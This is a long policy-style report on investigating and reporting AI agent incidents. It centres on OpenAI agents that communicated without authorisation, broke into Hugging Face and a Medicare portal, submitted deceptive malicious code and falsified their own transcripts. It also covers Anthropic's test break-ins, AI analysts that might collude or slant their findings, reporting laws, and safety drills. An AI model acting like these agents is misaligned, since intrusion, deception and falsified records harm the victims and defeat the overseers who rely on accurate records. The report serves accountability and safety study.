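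The sample was only 100, so by the usual statistical formula 93 successes are compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The method also cannot detect a missing agent that read the board but never wrote on it, because that agent left no message to sample. The method covers only the main board, although OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory took place there.

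Even a rough estimate of how much activity the records covered was useful. After the second visit, the investigators reported that their roughly 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, arrived at about 30%, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. Only on the third visit did the investigators learn that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

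About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant that the investigators could not change one condition and see whether the behaviour stopped, as the retailer's investigator did. Their account of motive therefore relies on what the agents wrote at the time, and extra transcripts could not replace the missing tests.

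### When a suspect reads the evidence

Three people could not have read this material themselves. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If each was only 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript. All 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

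The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could verify.

Some of their mistakes were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart it prepared, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries, and even a later search designed to find them missed some.

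The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analyst to review the case. It suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission, although their approval did not make it any less malicious.

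The third possibility is that the analysts lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this collusion might make a copy of it more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies, but are not confident that they would have. If the analysts did slant their reports, the resulting account probably makes the agents look better than they were, and it could also make them look more impressive and better organised.

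Better prompts helped somewhat. An investigator with more time could also have another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts, if the company allowed them to be shared externally. She could add transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the analyst reports, and she could choose some passages at random for people to read. In this inquiry, an analyst had usually picked the passages that people read, so human reading was a weak check on what the analysts had passed over.

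### Who controlled the inquiry

An investigation is independent if the organisation under investigation does not control its scope, its access or its published findings. OpenAI had considerable influence over all three.

It set the period, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The message boards that agents had used in training since May fell outside the period, as did the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope, which excluded the decision of 27 June even though that day fell within the agreed dates.

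OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some passages. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

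Critics of these terms mostly praise the investigators and blame OpenAI, which they think took credit for an independent investigation while keeping control of it. They want companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access the NTSB has after a plane crash and full control over what they publish. If companies refuse, the critics want a law requiring this after any sufficiently serious incident. The NTSB chooses its own questions, can compel a company to produce evidence, and decides what its report says. It relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help but writes its own conclusions. With the NTSB's powers, the investigators could have asked the on-call staff what they were thinking on 27 June.

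Wijk and his co-authors believe that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them investigate while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice to address gaps they had pointed out. It did not pay them. They also considered future incidents, since other companies may not invite outside investigators who are too hard on a company that volunteers. Some critics suggest that Congress should subpoena whatever OpenAI withheld, which would reveal more about this incident but could also discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

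The investigators admit that this concern influenced judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This honest admission is also the best evidence for the critics' case. Air accident investigators don't have the same concern, because they don't depend on a manufacturer such as Boeing to invite them back.

The findings about the agents' behaviour are still credible, because many are unflattering to OpenAI and the investigators published the weaknesses of their own methods in detail. But the inquiry provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI managed the danger, so OpenAI cannot fairly cite it on that question. A company could fix part of this problem without waiting for a law by letting the investigators choose the dates and questions and having a neutral lawyer settle disputes over redactions.

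Redactions are a problem at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In November METR published a separate report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts access and computing credits from them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the decision, arguing that the details could have shown rivals how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason to keep a training method secret, but it would be a much weaker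 reason to withhold an account of who ignored an alarm.

### The access METR wants

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations before this one began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks outside researchers need. The table compares that access with what the investigators had in August.

| Access METR wants | What the August inquiry had |
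|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the main board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred in training | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
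| Ablation tests, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. If agents that never practised collaborating in training ignored the message board, that would be strong evidence that the behaviour came from that practice. Such a test would be expensive for a large model, and the result might depend on details of the training that nobody can repeat exactly. This may be why METR treats the test as an extra.

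METR also wants investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Neither question was among the seven. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public the basic facts sooner. On that view, the August inquiry was a reasonable first stage, but someone still has to carry out the full inquiry.

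Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would have eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. METR and Anthropic can extend the inquiry by mutual consent, so Anthropic can refuse an extension. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that METR's November report on Anthropic is not the result of this inquiry.

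### Two reconstructions from other positions

Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the same attack using evidence from its own systems. Its forensic analysis identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. If all 700 attacking agents contributed, that is about 25 actions each, a tiny part of what their transcripts contain. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' planning or the message board.

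The victim's records are still a valuable check on the developer's. When an agent faked the result of a command in its own transcript, this did not change what had reached Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the intrusion, and concentrated on the agents' reasoning and collaboration.

Motive is harder to establish from a victim's logs. The transcripts suggest that more agents wanted to understand the scorer than to steal test solutions, which The Decoder reported as the aim of the attack. The Decoder's conclusion is a natural one when intruders open private datasets. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels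 carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But the distinction affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop an agent that wants to know how its work will be marked.

After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic searched its own archive for similar incidents, though it knew of none. The Straits Times reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, or about one for every 47,000 sessions. If each break-in had occupied a single session, a random check of 5% of the archive would have had only a 14% chance of finding any of them.

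The review was large but incomplete. On 9 September Anthropic said it had missed a set of test sessions, which it identified in August and which led it to a fourth breach. The breach dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had gone unreported for about eight months. Anthropic could find it only because it still had the records, which a 90-day deletion rule would have erased by early May.

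Wijk and his co-authors tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by tracing messages from the board back to the agents that wrote them. Anthropic could do a similar check by comparing its list of sessions with a record kept for another purpose, such as the bills for computing time or the test partner's logs. If a test appears in that record but not on the list, nobody has searched it.

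## Telling affected parties, regulators and other developers

Anthropic's fourth breach went unreported for about eight months because nobody at the company knew about it. Once a developer knows of a breach, it has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail. The organisation that an agent broke into, a regulator, and a rival developer running similar agents each need different information.

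### What each audience needs

Those affected should hear first, because they may still be able to limit the damage. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July 2026, Hugging Face needed to know only which credentials the agents held, when they had used them, where the traffic came from, and whether any agents were still running. A victim can act on these facts without knowing why the agents did it, so the developer can send a first notice within hours and correct it later. The maker of any flawed software should also be among the first to hear, because its other customers are exposed until it issues a fix. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory the day after responders found the compromise.

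Authorities have to decide whether anyone else is in danger and whether the company broke the law, so they need a brief notice within days and a fuller account later, with supporting evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) suggests requiring this kind of two-stage reporting for severe incidents, so that officials can judge whether to step in while the company is still investigating.

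Other developers need enough detail about how the failure happened to test their own systems for it. They can usually wait a few weeks, and they seldom need the victim's name. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A similar but less serious case occurred in AI development in 2026, when Anthropic searched its archive and found three break-ins only after OpenAI's incident had become public.

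### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Mayer Brown (2025) lists the main kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The bill text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four definitions.

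In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Only serious deception of the developer |
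| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | Only serious deception of the developer |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No |
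| EU code of practice | Similar harms involving a model with systemic risk, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not on their own |

As of December 2026, two of the four have yet to take effect in practice. The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Article 73 of the AI Act is tied to the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but Article 55 already obliges the providers it covers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code mainly specifies how many days that means.

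New York's deadline is the better drafted of the two American ones. Its 72 hours start as soon as the developer has facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has formally concluded that one has. The other deadline is 15 days from "discovering" an incident, which lets a company argue about when it discovered it.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines, though, and it is doubtful whether SB 53 covered the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under the act. The episode might still count as deception of the developer, because some of the agents falsified entries in their own transcripts and many tried to get around a check that they wrongly thought OpenAI was running. The act's exception for tests fits poorly, since ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception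 of the developer. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the episode better.

Under all four rules, the report also goes to a public authority, but none of them requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered.

### Do these rules reach models used only inside a company?

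California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, whether or not the model is on sale. Under both laws, developers reporting an incident must state whether it involved internal use, as Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute shows for SB 53. In New York, large developers will also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

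The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. Its recitals also exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a research model. If OpenAI never put that model on the market, the five-day reporting deadline in the EU's code of practice probably did not apply to it, even though the damage was the same as if a commercial model had caused it. An internal test of a model that is already on sale is a harder case, because the developer has duties throughout the model's life.

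Outsiders are also least likely to notice internal incidents. Users can post screenshots when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but if an agent in a test breaks into a server, the victim may see the intrusion and not know who was behind it. Hugging Face was in that position for several days.

Even where the law requires a report, the public may learn little from it. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's first annual summary covers the period to January 2027 at the earliest, and New York's follows a year later. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

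### Cruise's video

A legal duty to report does not guarantee a full account. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her before it stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

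The car's cameras had recorded all of this. Cruise's staff met several regulators the next day and planned to play the video without explaining what it showed. According to an inquiry that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The staff at the meetings did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left it out, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

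| Authority | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Fine of $500,000, with prosecution deferred after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

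The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. The finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for it, but it is plausible. In the first hours, news reports suggested that the taxi had caused the crash. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with showing that another driver had hit the woman first, and they left out the fact that a safety regulator most needed.

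The recorder worked in this case, but the company failed to describe the evidence adequately. It would have helped to require whoever reports an incident to state in words every harmful thing the system did, without relying on an attachment. The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of that size. Losing the permits did the company far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

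### The Australian Medicare portal

Regulators had at least heard about Cruise's crash. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore held the information for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. It may have wanted to confirm that the access was real, since transcripts can contain false entries. But a portal's operators can check that faster than anyone else if they have a date and an account name to search for. OpenAI could have said in a first notice that it was not yet certain.

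The victim can also lose evidence if notice is delayed. Suppose the portal keeps access logs for 90 days. On 10 September the oldest surviving entry would date from 12 June, so the logs would show no trace of an intrusion between 1 and 11 June. If notified on 31 August, the victim could have saved every entry from 2 June onwards.

None of the four rules above clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australian law has a scheme for data breaches, but it puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information and gives it 30 days to assess a suspected breach. That works when the holder discovers the intrusion, but here the intruder's developer knew about it and the holder may not have. A law that covers agents therefore needs to place a duty on the developer as well.

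### How NASA's reporting system works

The TWA crash at Dulles helped to persuade American officials that pilots needed somewhere to report mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to run it. A report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System goes through these steps:

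1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an event on a form and sends it to NASA. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report. If it describes a hazard that somebody should fix soon, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
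3. An analyst may call the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes names and other identifying details from the text, and blurs the time to a month and a quarter of the day.
5. The remaining text goes into a database that anyone can search. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes using the system. He once clipped the corner of the restricted airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", so he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing happened, but the same garbled message could have put another pilot in front of an airliner.

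A reporter like Accascina gets limited immunity, and the limits resemble those of a just culture. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. This waiver of penalties doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA can pursue a case it learns about from another source, such as a radar track, although the waiver may still spare the pilot the penalty.

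The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success to the removal of names, limits on enforcement, NASA's lack of regulatory power, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

Copying the system has proved difficult. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted organisation receive the reports is evidently not enough if companies have to opt in and see little benefit.

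### Comparing SAFE with its model

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the AI industry's most developed attempt at something similar. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of it on 4 August 2026, and the Linux Foundation cited NASA's system as an example of what it had in mind.

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organisations |
| Who receives reports | A public agency that does not regulate aviation | An exchange governed by its stakeholders, with governments as observers |
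| Events | Hazards, mistakes and near misses | Unauthorised access to outside systems, breaches of confidential information, continued probing of a live target, certain near misses |
| Deadline | Ten days, to qualify for immunity | Affected organisations as soon as possible; the exchange within four business days |
| Identity | NASA removes it | First report is confidential |
| Publication | Searchable database and monthly bulletin | Preliminary factual report within 30 days when appropriate; update on repairs within 90 days |
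| Legal protection | Waiver of penalties for honest mistakes | None |

SAFE is stronger in requiring members to warn the victim. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure. A similar duty on OpenAI would have brought the Medicare disclosure forward by at least a week. Axios quotes a clause in the draft requiring companies to report an incident even if they believed the environment was simulated, which describes Anthropic's three break-ins fairly well.

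The missing immunity is a serious weakness. A pilot who files a report with NASA gets useful protection in return. A company that files with SAFE gives a detailed account of its own failure to an organisation that includes its competitors, with no promise that a court won't order SAFE to hand it over. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That may be true of security teams, who already share warnings about hackers. But it is harder for a company to admit that its own agent carried out an attack than to warn others about someone else's, and its lawyers will probably be more cautious about such an admission.

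Accascina's main complaint is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The exchange would belong to the participating organisations, and the draft gives no role to any international public body. He compares this with the early governance of internet names and addresses, where industry moved quickly but international legitimacy took about twenty years to build. He thinks public bodies should help define what counts as an incident, but don't need a veto or access to confidential reports.

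SAFE's deadlines would probably have changed little in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had run from Monday 20 July, when responders found the credentials, it would have had to give SAFE a confidential report by 24 July, publish a preliminary report by 19 August and provide an update on repairs by 18 October. OpenAI went public on 21 July, according to a reader's comment below the CircleID article, and issued its technical report in August. So it did much of this without any exchange, and the attack on Hugging Face was already over by 20 July. Only the draft's rule on near misses might have made a difference, if somebody had used it in late May, when agents first reached the internet.

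### What has become of SAFE

SAFE appears to have remained a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments, and neither a finished version nor a first set of cases seems to have followed.

The alliance may grow. In October Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" more companies, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. When asked whether rivals would share information, Weatherford conceded that some companies would always ask whether doing so was good for business.

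Their absence is a problem because participants in the exchange need incidents to learn from, and the best-documented ones so far happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Frontier developers also have their own forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement under which signatories share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could spread warnings among the companies most likely to need them, but the agreement doesn't include a hospital or a government whose portal an agent has entered.

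### Confidential or public?

The best argument for confidentiality is that people report more when reports can't hurt them. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but the two million reports to NASA also support the argument. Some details should also stay private for a while because they would help attackers. If OpenAI had published the flaw in Artifactory before JFrog could fix it, anyone could have used it.

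Public disclosure, however, reaches people whom nobody thought to notify. Anthropic is not a member of the alliance behind SAFE, so a confidential report to that exchange would not have prompted Anthropic to search its own archive. Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to mistake an embarrassing report for a dangerous one. Accascina sensibly proposes that, by default, individual reports stay confidential and the lessons become public. Any exception should be narrow and temporary, and the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

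That default suits near misses better than actual harm. A victim has a claim to know who entered its systems and what they took, and the public has a reasonable interest in knowing which company's agent attacked a health service. Similarly, in aviation, NASA withholds the name of a pilot who strayed into the wrong airspace, but investigators publish the airline and flight number after a crash.

### Mandatory or voluntary?

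Mandatory reporting of serious harm has a better record than voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim cite research by Aniket Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file an estimated 90% of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. Dixon and Frase (2024) write in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary schemes in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

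Companies can use exemptions and vague wording to avoid reporting, however. Some states did not require notice if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole. When NHTSA's rules on reporting defects were vague, carmakers denied that faults were defects or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had disputed. AI developers could make similar arguments about SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk".

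A duty to report only serious harm also misses most of what there is to learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a regulator told only about major harm would miss more than 99% of them. An agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Such behaviour also has no patch and no identification number to publish, so the existing system for sharing software flaws doesn't capture it.

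It would be hard to make all near misses reportable by law. An AI developer may see thousands of blocked actions a day, so a legal definition would either flood the regulator with reports or let the company choose what to report. A voluntary channel works better, provided that the people who receive the reports cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of penalties discourages people from reporting the incidents others could learn from. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Dixon and Frase propose a similar design, with a third system for reports from the public.

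In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a confidential federal hub for voluntary reports at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate companies. They estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors would get earlier or fuller access to others' reports, an incentive to take part that the railways' scheme apparently lacked.

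The evidence from other industries has limits. Wei and Heim chose their nine cases because each had a well-established reporting system, so their study provides little evidence about industries where reporting never took hold. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they doubt that aviation's voluntary model will transfer to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but AI developers have almost none.

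Even so, the evidence supports a fairly clear division between how developers report harm and how they report near misses. The law should require them to warn victims at once and to report actual harm and intrusions to an authority within days, with penalties for omissions. They should report near misses to a body that has no enforcement powers and publishes what it learns. The legal protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs, or a company could keep any evidence out of court by attaching it to a report.

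The anonymity in NASA's method will not transfer to AI developers, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build frontier models. If a bulletin described 1,200 agents exchanging notes through a package store, everyone in the industry would know whose they were, even with the developer's name removed. Developers would instead have to be protected by limits on what regulators and opposing lawyers may do with their reports.

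## Judging whether a safety culture works

Once developers start reporting near misses, people will compare the totals, but these are a poor guide to safety culture because a company that reports many will look worse than one that admits to none. Written policies aren't much better, since any company can forbid retaliation on paper. To judge whether a safety culture works, an assessor has to find out what people do when safety requires them to give something up, and she can test some of this directly.

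### What an assessor can observe

- Decisions made under pressure. The useful cases are those in which caution would have delayed a launch or lost a customer. The assessor can take a company's last ten releases and compare the safety conditions it set for each with the ones it had met on the day. If managers waived a condition in the final week, she can ask who agreed and on what evidence. If safety staff objected to none of the ten, they may have been afraid to, or nobody may have asked them.
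- Time from alert to stop. The clock starts when the monitoring system raises the alert and ends when the last process has stopped, not when somebody opens a ticket. The slowest cases matter most. If responders stop 19 runs in five minutes each and a twentieth in nine hours, the median is five minutes, but one agent had nine hours to do damage.
- Share of reports answered. The total has to include reports that are still open. Suppose staff file 80 reports in a year and 60 get a proper reply, which is 75%. A company that leaves out 15 open cases can claim 92%.
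- Retrieval of an old run. If staff can produce the complete record of a run from two months ago, then the recorder, the retention rule and the index all worked for that run.

OpenAI's responders were faster to stop a run in September 2026 than in July, but two events are too few to establish a trend.

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once managers earn a bonus for improving it. For example, a team can answer every report on time by replying only "thank you, we are looking into this". The assessor should therefore ask a sample of the people who filed reports whether the reply dealt with their concern.

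### An alarm drill and a retrieval drill

Real emergencies are rare, so a company that waits for one will learn about its weaknesses late. It can run two drills in the meantime.

In the alarm drill, someone outside the research team starts a harmless job that behaves like an escaping agent. It might send a request from its sandbox to an outside address that the company secretly owns. Only the organiser and one senior manager know about the drill. A good time is a Sunday night in the week before a launch, when people are most tempted to let a run continue. The responders get an ordinary alert that isn't marked as a test.

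In the retrieval drill, the assessor names a run from two months ago and asks for everything about it. She should choose the run from the bills for computing time, because they also cover runs that bypassed the recorder.

| Drill | Pass mark | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The alert reaches someone outside the project within 5 minutes | The monitor doesn't cover this kind of run, or only the team with the deadline gets the alert |
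| Alarm | Somebody responds within 10 minutes, or software calls a second person | The company depends on one person being awake |
| Alarm | The job stops within 30 minutes without anyone asking permission | Responders lack the authority to stop it, or fear blame for a false alarm |
| Alarm | No process is still running and no credential still works | The off switch cuts off the model but leaves its programs and accounts in place |
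| Alarm | Nobody restarts the job without outside approval | The project team controls the restart |
| Retrieval | Staff find the run within an hour | Some runs bypass the recorder, or the index is broken |
| Retrieval | The transcript, versions, permissions and approvals arrive within a working day | The company deleted them too early, or can't match its logs to each other |
| Retrieval | The hashes match a copy held outside the company | Somebody changed the record, or it is damaged |
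| Retrieval | An engineer from another team can work out who authorised the agent's actions | The log contains actions but not authority |

These pass marks are suggestions, except for the 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's own limit for proving an alert false. A company that deletes all its transcripts after 30 days will fail the retrieval drill no matter how competent its staff are, and the fault then lies with whoever chose the retention period.

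Passing a few drills is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A company that runs one alarm drill a month and passes all twelve in a year could still have a true failure rate of up to about 22%, by the usual 95% standard (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But running too many drills does harm, because responders who expect a test will relax. The organiser should reveal the test only after the job has stopped. Managers should not discipline anyone over the result, or colleagues will warn each other that a drill is coming.

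### When reports double and incidents fall

Suppose a developer's staff file 40 near-miss reports in one year and 80 in the next, while serious incidents fall from 4 to 3. These figures may mean that people are speaking up more and the company is getting safer, but reports would also double if the work became twice as dangerous and staff were no more willing to report near misses than before. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity in the hospital units she studied.

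The fall in serious incidents hardly helps, because the company had only seven over the two years. If the danger had not changed, each incident was equally likely to fall in either year, and the later year would have three or fewer half the time. If the danger had doubled, each incident would have a two-in-three chance of falling in the later year, but there would still be a 17% chance of three or fewer that year. The count also includes only incidents the company knows about. Anthropic's total for 2026 rose from three to four when it found test sessions that its first search had missed.

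The most useful extra figure is the share of near misses that staff report. The company can estimate it by using a monitor with fixed rules to search each year's transcripts for near misses, then checking how many also appeared in staff reports. The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if honesty grew | Year 2, if danger grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Near misses found by the monitor | 50 | 50 | 100 |
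| Of these, also reported by staff | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated share reported | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Estimated total of near misses | 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 | 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200 | 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400 |

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the monitor and the staff find near misses independently. If staff mostly report events that the monitor just paged them about, the estimated share of near misses that staff report will be too high and the estimated total too low. The samples also need to be reasonably large. If the monitor had found only 25 near misses in each year, a rise from 20% to 40% could easily be chance.

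The company should also check whether the number of agent runs grew or its definition of a near miss widened. If runs doubled, 400 near misses represent the same risk per run as before, although outsiders face twice as many dangerous events. More signed reports of people's own mistakes suggest growing trust, especially if they come from teams that used to report nothing, whereas a rise in severe events reported by the same few teams suggests growing danger.

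### Do safety surveys predict accidents?

Many industries measure safety culture with a questionnaire, usually about safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers have compared the answers with accident records in enough studies to allow meta-analyses.

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that groups of workers with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39 across 13 samples with 421 groups, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. For individual workers' perceptions, it was only −0.14, across 27 samples with 27,639 people. A developer should therefore compare teams and not read too much into one unhappy employee's answers.

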